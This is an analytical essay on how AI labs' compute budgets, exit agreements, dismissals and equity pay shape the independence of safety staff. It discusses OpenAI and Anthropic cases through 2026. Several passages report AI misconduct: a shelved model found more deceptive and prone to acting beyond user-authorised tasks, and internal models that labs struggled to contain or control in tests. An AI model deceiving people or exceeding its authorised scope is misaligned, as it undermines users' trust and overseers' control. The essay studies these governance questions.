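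One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. If a lab had secured 100,000 chips when it made such a pledge, a team that lasted that long would have been due about 16,700 chip-years (one chip running for one year) under the first reading, 4,200 under the second, and 800 to 1,700 under the third.

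| Meaning of "20% over four years" | First ten months | All four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 16,700 chip-years | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5% in every year | 4,200 chip-years | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 800 chip-years | 20,000 chip-years |

Only the last of these readings is consistent with the 1% to 2% that The New Yorker reported, and OpenAI closed the team long before most of the chips would have arrived. The New Yorker's percentages may refer to the company's total compute at the time, which was probably larger than in July 2023. But even if the total had doubled, the team would have received only 2% to 4% of the July 2023 amount.

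OpenAI's wording left other gaps. The company promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said that many teams would contribute, so leadership could have counted chips used outside the safety team. The amount was also fixed at 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. If a lab's compute doubled every year, that amount would be 1.25% of its total after four years. A clearer promise would set a share of current compute, name the team that gets it and specify the type of chip, since an old cluster could meet the percentage but be of little use.

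The team must also be able to spend its budget without asking permission. At OpenAI, a new project that needed more than the quarterly allocation required approval from executives who were also responsible for products and other research. They could refuse by saying there were no chips to spare, without objecting to the research itself. The budget should also belong to a post and not depend on the standing of whoever holds it. Otherwise it may disappear when that person leaves, as the team's influence seems to have done when Sutskever left. If leadership can abolish the team, the agreement must specify which other safety researchers will get its chips.

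Finally, someone outside leadership must be able to check the records and enforce the promise. Leike took his complaint to Murati, who had been involved in the refusals. The nonprofit board could have stepped in, but its new members owed their seats to the crisis that had brought Altman back. The public apparently didn't learn of the shortage until Leike mentioned it when he resigned, ten months after the pledge. Kahn's article gave the details four days later. An outside auditor who published the team's compute use each quarter would have exposed the shortfall much earlier, though a lab could ignore an auditor who could only publish. A contract that a court could enforce, or a regulator with access to the records, would put more pressure on the lab.

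The main drawback of a separate budget is waste. Chips might sit idle while other teams, including other safety teams, waited for them, and researchers with guaranteed compute have less reason to drop a weak idea. The team could lend out chips it wasn't using, as long as it could take them back without an argument. A separate budget also doesn't change pay, promotion or equity, so researchers with enough compute to find a problem may still be afraid to report it. OpenAI never gave the team such a budget, so the case illustrates the need for one better than it shows how well one would work.

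### The exit agreements

Staff who had failed to persuade leadership could still resign and explain why in public, but OpenAI's exit paperwork made this very risky. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the terms on May 17, 2024, the day Leike published his criticisms.

When employees joined, the papers for their profit participation units said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the units, including vested ones. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, and few people gave the line much thought.

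The document they received on leaving went much further, with a non-disparagement clause that lasted for life and covered even criticism based on public information. Excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, show that a former employee who broke the agreement would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". OpenAI sometimes gave people only a week to sign, according to leaked documents that Vox published and Gizmodo summarised.

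Anyone who refused to sign the exit agreement could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. OpenAI could also make former employees' equity much less useful without cancelling it, by excluding them from the tender offers in which they could sell it. Those who signed had to keep the agreement secret "now and forever", so they could not warn colleagues who were thinking of leaving or tell a journalist why they had no comment.

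Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, expecting to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. A person close to the company told Vox they knew of nobody who had refused before him. A few others later said they had never been bound by the terms, in some cases because OpenAI had not offered them the agreement.

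Altman responded the day after Vox's report, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed by the provision, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. That was around the time Kokotajlo refused to sign.

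Vox then published documents that cast doubt on both men's accounts. Kwon had signed a separation letter under which a departing employee had to sign the release within 60 days to keep any vested units, according to an excerpt posted by Hasnain, a blogger. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature, dated April 10, 2023, was on incorporation papers for the company that held the employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI the power to take back vested units. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a rival, and his declaration supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

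Altman's signature proves that he had the chance to know about the clause, but not that he read it, since chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers prepare. But these terms governed a large part of the staff's pay, and several senior executives had handled them for years. It seems more likely than not that Altman knew in general terms what the company could do to people who left, even if he had never read the letters they received.

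On May 23, 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also said it would remove the nondisparagement clause from those papers and release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of former employees. Mutual agreements are usually negotiated individually, so the exception may have applied mostly to senior people, who would also have had the most to disclose.

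Some former employees were still unsure where they stood after the release. Several posted their emails from OpenAI under the LessWrong post. In one, the company said it was releasing the recipient from the non-disparagement clause, while in another it said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. One person who had been released still felt bound not to mention that the agreement had existed, and asked OpenAI for permission before saying anything. Some former staff signed the "Right to Warn" letter that June, and whistleblowers later complained about OpenAI's agreements to the US securities regulator.

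### Why an unused threat can work

OpenAI told the press that it had "not and never will take away vested equity", according to Quartz. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the threat was harmless, because nearly everyone signed the exit agreements and the company had little occasion to carry it out.

Someone with $3 million of vested units who saw a 5% chance of losing them by criticising OpenAI would face an expected loss of $150,000, while most of the benefits of speaking out would go to other people. The lack of past cases did little to reassure people, because nobody knew what OpenAI would do to the first person to test the agreement. Several lawyers and former employees thought the agreement was probably unenforceable, but finding out would have meant a lawsuit against a very rich company. Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs,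 their vested equity or both.

The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could reasonably have concluded that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI because they had few complaints. By the LessWrong post's estimate, more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, and some of them had gone on to work in AI policy or at organisations that evaluate AI models.

One former employee who had signed an exit agreement and moved to METR wrote under the post that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and had sold their equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest. In their experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements discouraged criticism more, and so did labs' informal power to stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on the staff. If that is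 typical, cancelling the exit agreements removed only one of several reasons to keep quiet, and perhaps not the biggest.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, in spring 2024, shortly before it closed the team, and said that he had leaked information. By his account, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises, OpenAI really fired him over a memo he had written about what he saw as the company's terrible security. He says that OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing the memo with the board and then looked for a reason to fire him. He also says that the information was not confidential, that colleagues regularly shared similar material, and that someone at the company told him outright that he would have kept his job if he had not sent the memo. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

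Both accounts could be partly true if Aschenbrenner broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone else. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other researchers who shared similar documents, but it has not made this public. As with the three safety employees it dismissed in October 2026, outsiders have a detailed account from one side and a brief one from the other.

Aschenbrenner was also one of the few employees who had refused to sign the letter supporting Altman. Fewer than 70 people declined to sign. If they later lost their jobs more often than similar colleagues who signed, that would suggest retaliation, but a single case cannot establish it.

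The reprimand is troubling even if the dismissal was fair. The board was legally in charge of OpenAI, so giving it a security memo was not a leak to outsiders. Companies have some reason to want employees to go to their managers first, since directors cannot investigate every complaint. But Aschenbrenner says he raised the problem inside the company first, and went to the board only after OpenAI failed to respond and a major security incident followed.

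## Resignations, firings and staff leverage in 2026

After 2024, most people who left OpenAI could criticise it without risking their vested equity. By 2026, current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were also openly criticising their employers. In February, researchers responsible for building safeguards at the two companies quit within about a week of each other and publicly warned of the risks, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*.

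These resignations, like Gebru's exit from Google, reveal little about whether the staff who stayed had been captured. The autumn's events reveal more, because some employees spoke out and stayed while OpenAI dismissed others.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He worked on making models more capable, not on reviewing their safety. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In a post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff did not grasp the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less careful.

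Employees who accept that argument can believe the technology might kill everyone and still decide, without any threat from leadership, that their own company should keep building it.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse, and said in an Axios interview that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). He expected that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought that colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify going faster. These are an insider's impressions after four months and a forecast about incentives, not evidence that Anthropic had overruled its safety staff.

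Coxon gave up a lot of money to leave Anthropic. He said employees had to stay for six months before their shares vested, and he left two months before he would have reached that point in November. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which Nolan reported could come as early as mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion.

Coxon told Mills that, having forfeited his shares, he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasted him with researchers who had resigned from Google after years of work, presumably with vested stock. People often suspect AI researchers of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. The forfeited shares are a good reason to believe Coxon was sincere, though they have no bearing on whether his forecast was right. He kept equity in OpenAI, which might profit from a rival's embarrassment,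 but his post also criticised OpenAI.

Two senior colleagues then publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who headed the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. Marks thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

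Neither appears to have lost a job over this, even though they posted about five weeks before the hoped-for listing. It would be hard to call them captured. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned about safety, so it could tolerate warnings about AI in general without changing its plans. A harder test would come if a safety lead publicly opposed the release of a particular model Anthropic was about to sell.

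### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson worked much closer to releases. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In three and a half years at the company, he led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), or an average of one launch every three and a half months.

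Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, arguing that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wrote that the company had "thrived by trial and error", but that fixing problems as they appear will not work once AI agents can do serious damage on their own. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He thought new rules and laws would not be enough by themselves. In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he told Simon (2026) that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI.

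OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. According to Digital Market Reports, it also said it slows down when needed.

Robinson had seen many more releases from the inside than Coxon had, so his criticism of how OpenAI prepares them deserves more weight. His complaint was mainly about pace and habits. A report writer under a tight schedule may do honest work and still have no time to follow up a strange test result. Job protection or cash pay would not give the writer more time.

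### The October dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around October 1. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

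Korbak was the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. By his account, OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He wrote that the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that he received no details and nothing in writing.

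Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was discussing with other companies how to keep models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour. He wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their joint letter that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

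OpenAI gave a different reason to Wang, who helped lead its work on safety cases, telling her that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

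The three also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment. No court, regulator or board committee appears to have published a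 finding since.

OpenAI is probably right that it did not dismiss them just for their opinions. On September 10, Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Such opinions were common at the company. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a July petition calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI did not dismiss everyone who signed.

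Korbak and Balesni stood out for how much they talked to outsiders. OpenAI has good reasons to control such conversations, since a rival could learn a lot from a careless description of a new model. It also had reason to take unauthorised access to an executive's email seriously, although many employers would give a warning to someone who reported the mistake at once. The dismissals may have been fair if the company has proof of repeated violations, but so far it has asked outsiders to take this on trust.

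OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time but, oddly, gave Wang a very different reason. The company may have found unrelated violations while searching for the source of a leak, or leadership may have wanted these particular people gone and looked for violations. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI treated anyone else who had broken the same rules, as with Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

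Staff who remain at OpenAI can become more cautious without knowing which explanation is right. An employee who works with an outside evaluator sends hundreds of messages that somebody could later call a breach. The risk is greater when the company is still writing the rules, as Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was during the Hugging Face investigation. Someone who never speaks to an evaluator doesn't face this risk, so the safest choice for a career is to tell evaluators less, which makes the evaluators' work worse even if they keep their access. OpenAI signed its agreements with outside evaluators the month after the dismissals, so the dismissals did not end such partnerships, as the three had feared they would.

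### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The week of the dismissals also brought good evidence that leadership had not captured OpenAI's safety unit. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model planned for October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. Reuters also cited the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

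A lab whose safety staff approve whatever leadership wants would not cancel a flagship launch because of their tests. But a model that often ignores instructions is also a bad product, and customers might have complained within days. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and it had another model ready, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched on September 29 at a fifth of Astra's price. Safety and commercial interest largely favored the same decision, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

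OpenAI's political decisions are a different kind of evidence of staff leverage, because they did not directly involve safety tests. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

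OpenAI said it based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology. Curi's sources close to the companies said instead that executives had come to expect some regulation and wanted to shape it. Employees who claim credit for a change may overestimate their part in it. The donation is the most convincing example, since Brockman had already planned to give the money and researchers had objected to that specific group.

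### Why scarce skills give staff leverage

Few people know how to improve the best AI models, and several rich companies want to hire them. Curi reported that competition in 2025 drove pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some also won favourable vesting schedules, and company policies left them largely free to argue in public. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

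An employee's threat to leave works if the lab would lose more from the departure than from giving in, and if the employee can afford to go. Suppose a top researcher threatens to resign unless the lab delays a release by one month. The delay would cost the lab $20 million, while losing the researcher would cost it $50 million. The threat is credible because a rival has offered to match the researcher's pay and replace any forfeited shares, so the lab saves $30 million by agreeing to the delay.

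Suppose the person who writes the safety report makes the same threat. The lab could replace the writer for $1 million, while the writer would forfeit $2 million of unvested equity by leaving. Refusing would save the lab $19 million even if the writer left, and the writer may well stay. Twenty such employees would have to leave together for replacing them to cost as much as the delay.

These figures are invented, but the events of 2026 fit the general pattern. Coxon was able to give up Anthropic's shares after working for two leading labs, and he still owned part of one of them. Robinson's departure did not stop OpenAI from releasing a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, about six weeks after his essay. The company evidently replaced him or managed without him.

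### Who can use this leverage

Leverage varies among safety staff as well as between safety and capability staff. Hubinger and Marks lead research that few people could take over, and rival labs would presumably want to hire them. A reviewer who checks whether a team has completed the required tests is easier to replace, even if the check matters more to a particular release. Reviewers' best work also does less for their reputation with other employers, because harm avoided leaves no record, and they may have signed an agreement not to discuss the work.

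Reviewers also need confidential information to make their case. Coxon could describe the race between labs without revealing any test results. A reviewer who thinks a model is too deceptive to release has to explain what happened in the tests, and doing so outside the company could get them fired. California and some other places protect certain disclosures, but an employer can still say it fired someone for breaking an unrelated rule.

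Even scarce skills offer limited protection against dismissal. Korbak and Balesni were both well placed to find other work because of their earlier careers, yet OpenAI chose to lose them. Good job prospects elsewhere make dismissal less painful, but they prevent it only if leadership would rather keep the person.

Safety staff can make up for some of this by acting together. A lab could easily replace one report writer, but losing its whole safety unit would cause a public scandal and leave it unable to follow its own release policy. Capability researchers can also support them, as many did by signing the July petition. Resigning, by contrast, uses up an employee's leverage all at once. This is a problem with the advice of deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who in October urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs.

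Staff leverage does not inherently favour safety. OpenAI's staff also threatened to resign in November 2023, to bring back Sam Altman. Researchers pushed for caution in 2026 because many of them had become frightened, and a lab could reduce that pressure by hiring people who worry less. Researchers' skills may also become less scarce as AI systems do more of the research. Safety staff who depend on the support of powerful colleagues would then lose some of their protection, even if the lab's rules stayed the same.

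### Doubts about unreleased models

By late November, the disagreement had extended to unreleased models. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

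OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company promised to let its safety staff make these decisions.

If labs kept their strongest models to themselves, leadership would still need capability researchers to train and use those models, but safety staff could lose influence. Robinson's team wrote its reports for launches, and a model that never launches may never need one. Reviewers would keep their influence only if the lab also required their approval before its own employees could use the model.

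## Paying safety staff in company shares

Safety reviewers usually own part of the company whose models they review. In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered equity on top of salary in job listings for safety roles. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity.

That was a senior post, and few pay figures for ordinary safety staff are public. A 2024 estimate put the pay of mid-level engineers and researchers at large labs at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. The estimate covers technical staff in general, and the labs have become far more valuable since.

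### Vesting and tender offers

In April 2025, OpenAI cut the time new employees must wait before any of their equity vests from the usual 12 months to six, and in December it told staff that it was ending the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The change applied to new hires in general. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, explained that the company wanted them to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first equity.

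OpenAI was competing for talent and was probably thinking of bold research, but safety staff also take a risk when they object to a release. Suppose a new reviewer receives $2 million of equity that vests evenly over four years, or about $42,000 a month. With a 12-month wait, a reviewer dismissed after 11 months would lose the roughly $458,000 accrued by then. Without the wait, they would keep that amount but still lose the other $1.5 million. Jacob Coxon forfeited his Anthropic shares because the company still had a six-month wait in 2026.

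OpenAI has also held large tender offers, including one in October 2025 in which current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to Reuters. A reviewer who sold shares in that offer has less to lose if the company's value later falls.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. In its final prospectus, staff options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, covered about 1.77 billion shares. Restricted stock units, which turn into shares when they vest, covered another 1.03 billion. Together these shares were worth about $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Exercising all the options would cost staff about $5.2 billion, at an average of $2.91 per share.

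None of the restricted stock units had met their length-of-service condition when the shares began trading. The units were worth about $85 billion at $83 a share, but staff would receive them only if they stayed long enough. Some of the options may also have been unvested.

The whole pool averages about $44 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but early employees hold far more than recent ones. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited outside estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. These figures cover all staff, not just safety staff. A safety researcher who joined in 2022 may be richer than most executives elsewhere, while one hired in 2026 may have little vested equity.

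Most of this wealth was still hard to sell. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) put the first-day limit at 315 million shares, which also covered directors, consultants and former employees. Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, during which they may not sell freely. The founders' lock-up can last up to 365 days (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

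Until spring 2027, many reviewers will own shares that they mostly cannot sell but whose price they can check every minute. The price fell 8.5% on the second day of trading. A fall of that size would take $425,000 off a $5 million holding, with no safety decision involved. Some reviewers may get used to such swings and worry less about how their own decisions affect the price, while others may think about the price more often.

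A large fortune can also make a reviewer more independent, because someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can lose their job without financial hardship. A colleague whose $10 million of shares are still locked up may be just as rich on paper but has much more reason to care about the next launch.

### The proposal to pay reviewers in cash

A 2024 proposal would have labs pay cash instead of equity to their risk evaluators, the staff who judge whether a model is safe to build or release. This would remove the conflict of interest that equity creates, and no one would have to prove that the conflict had ever changed a decision.

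Critics replied that young companies pay in equity because they are short of cash. One participant in the debate estimated that paying a thousand technical staff entirely in cash would cost a large lab another $600 million a year. But few of those staff evaluate risks, and by the same estimate, replacing the equity of 50 reviewers would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford that, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A 20-person start-up might struggle, although it could sell investors the shares it would otherwise have given to reviewers.

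Equity also attracts talent, which is a harder objection to answer. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $965 billion in three years, according to a July 2026 article by 董, *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, which relays a report in The Information. A $600,000 grant made at the start of that period would have grown to about $145 million, before accounting for dilution from new shares. No lab would pay a reviewer that much in cash. Without equity, good candidates might choose research jobs, leaving reviews to people with fewer options.

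A higher salary would make up for some of this, and a lab could invest reviewers' deferred pay in a broad share fund so that it could still grow. A company already worth $1.5 trillion is also much less likely to grow as it did in its early years, so a new recruit gives up less by taking cash than an early one would have. Some people would accept lower pay for a job in which others trusted their judgement, but a lab that relied on this would leave its reviewers to bear the financial cost of their independence.

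The lab would also have to decide who counts as a risk evaluator. Many people who influence a verdict spend most of their time building models or running research teams. If only official reviewers gave up equity, a researcher who moved to reviewing for a year would take a large pay cut, and few would volunteer. A lab could pay the difference in cash, but it would still have to deal with the shares the researcher already owned.

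Reviewers paid in cash could still buy shares themselves. Since Anthropic's listing, anyone with a brokerage account can own part of it, and employees of unlisted labs can buy shares in the companies that supply or fund their employers. Labs could forbid such purchases in reviewers' contracts and require reviewers to disclose their investments. Even without a ban, shares that reviewers buy themselves have an advantage over unvested equity, because reviewers keep them if they are dismissed.

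The people who make the final decision usually hold far more equity than the reviewers. Fore put the stakes of Anthropic's seven founders at about $19.9 billion each. If blocking a release lowered the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper. Paying reviewers in cash would not reduce that loss, but it might make their warnings more honest, which would make it harder for leadership to say later that nobody had objected.

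Some of the people who oversee Anthropic's leadership have no such stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be "financially disinterested" and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and employees receive a special class of stock that lets them vote on certain limited questions. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that founders and employees could together overrule the trust. If so, most of the people able to overrule the trustees would own shares in the company.

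### Four ways to pay the reviewer

The reviewer in the opening example stood to lose about $450,000 by blocking a release: $200,000 from the risk of dismissal and $250,000 from a lower share price. Different pay arrangements would change these amounts.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from dismissal | Loss from share price |
|---|---|---|
| All cash, on the old vesting schedule | $200,000 | $0 |
| Deferred cash, paid even after dismissal | $0 | $0 |
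| Vested shares already sold on a fixed schedule | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Cash bonus set by a board committee | $200,000 | $0 |

The all-cash figures assume the lab buys out the reviewer's existing shares. If it changed only future pay, the reviewer would still own $5 million of equity, and the expected loss would at first stay at $450,000. Paying in cash also removes the financial reason for caution that shares can provide.

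Deferred cash can prevent the remaining loss, which the reviewer would suffer if dismissed. The lab could put the unpaid $2 million in an outside trust account and pay it on the original dates, whether or not the reviewer still worked there. The lab would then find it harder to keep an employee who wanted to leave for a rival, and it might have to pay someone it had dismissed for selling secrets.

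Labs would therefore want an exception for misconduct. This could bring back much of the original problem, because outsiders may be unable to check the charge, as with OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. If the reviewer thought the lab could get such a charge upheld half the time, the expected loss would be $100,000. An arbitrator whom leadership could not appoint or remove might reduce that loss further.

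Selling on a fixed schedule lets the lab keep paying in equity. If the reviewer sold the $3 million of vested shares in 12 equal monthly lots, the loss from a 5% price fall would drop from $250,000 to $175,000 after six months and $100,000 after a year. The $2 million of unvested equity would still depend on the price and on keeping the job. Lock-ups also restrict early sales. Under Anthropic's limits, someone with $3 million of vested shares could have sold only about $300,000 on the first day.

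The schedule has to be fixed in advance because a reviewer may know before investors do that a launch is about to be cancelled, and trading on that knowledge would usually be illegal. In July 2026 Anthropic was considering making all employees sell on preset schedules, which companies normally use only for executives, according to 董. It hoped to keep sharing information freely with staff without exposing them to insider-trading charges, and to prevent them from all selling at once. A lawyer quoted in the article said that employees would no longer be free to trade when they wanted.

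A preset schedule for selling shares can also affect when a reviewer raises a warning. A reviewer with a large sale due on Friday has a reason to wait until the following Monday to report bad test results. Small, frequent sales weaken this incentive. So does a rule that pauses a reviewer's sales while they work on a release decision, although they would then hold more shares during the decision.

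To pay reviewers a bonus instead of shares, the board committee would need a way to recognise good reviewing. Rewarding blocked releases would encourage false alarms, while rewarding smooth launches would give reviewers much the same incentive as owning shares. The committee could pay reviewers for accurately forecasting which problems would appear after release, but it could not check forecasts about models that were blocked. It would probably rely on the opinions of people who had worked with the reviewer, many of whom would have wanted the launch.

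That could create a new loss. A reviewer who expected a $500,000 bonus and saw a 20% chance that blocking a release would halve it would lose another $50,000 on average by blocking it. Committee members may also have a financial interest in the decision, since Anthropic's non-founder directors were among the people allowed to sell shares on the first day. Control over the bonus doesn't protect the reviewer's job unless the committee must also approve any dismissal.

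Some participants in the 2024 debate suggested more unusual rewards, such as paying evaluators nothing until credible evidence proved them right, and then giving them a huge prize. This would exclude people without savings and make the rest dependent on whoever supported them while they waited. Another suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be both safe and enormously beneficial. That would give reviewers a reason to care about the right outcome, but somebody would have to decide when AI had met that standard, perhaps decades later.

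In this example, deferred cash helps the reviewer most, provided that someone independent judges any misconduct charge. It would be expensive for a small lab, and a reviewer whose job was already secure would gain almost as much from ordinary cash pay.

### Risk officers at banks

Banks have faced a similar problem for much longer. A chief risk officer, the executive who watches for dangerous loans and trades, may have to oppose colleagues who earn the bank far more money. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) studied just over 70 large listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010.

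One study of banks built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index reflected whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period studied, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

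*Financial Regulation and Securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and colleagues, 2009) examined risky US mortgages that lenders sold to investors. A lender that will soon sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. This problem was smaller, but still present, at lenders whose risk manager earned a larger share of the top executives' total pay.

Neither result proves that paying a risk officer more makes a bank safer. A bank that is well run, or has a cautious chief executive, might hire a respected risk officer, pay that person well and also avoid bad loans, in which case changing only the pay would achieve little. Using the previous year's index makes it less likely that low risk led to the strong risk officer, but caution can last for years and affect both. The index also combines pay with the work of the board's committee, so it cannot isolate any effect of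 pay.

The bank studies also measured how much risk officers earned compared with other executives, and much of that pay was in shares. They support giving the head of safety a senior position and pay to match, but provide little evidence on whether that pay should be in cash. A lab could test this more directly by giving the same ambiguous test results to reviewers with and without equity, assigned at random, and comparing their verdicts.

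### Pledges to give shares away

Many Anthropic employees plan to give away much of their equity, but this may not remove their interest in the share price. About half the staff take part in the company's donation programme. According to Canelakes, the company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion.

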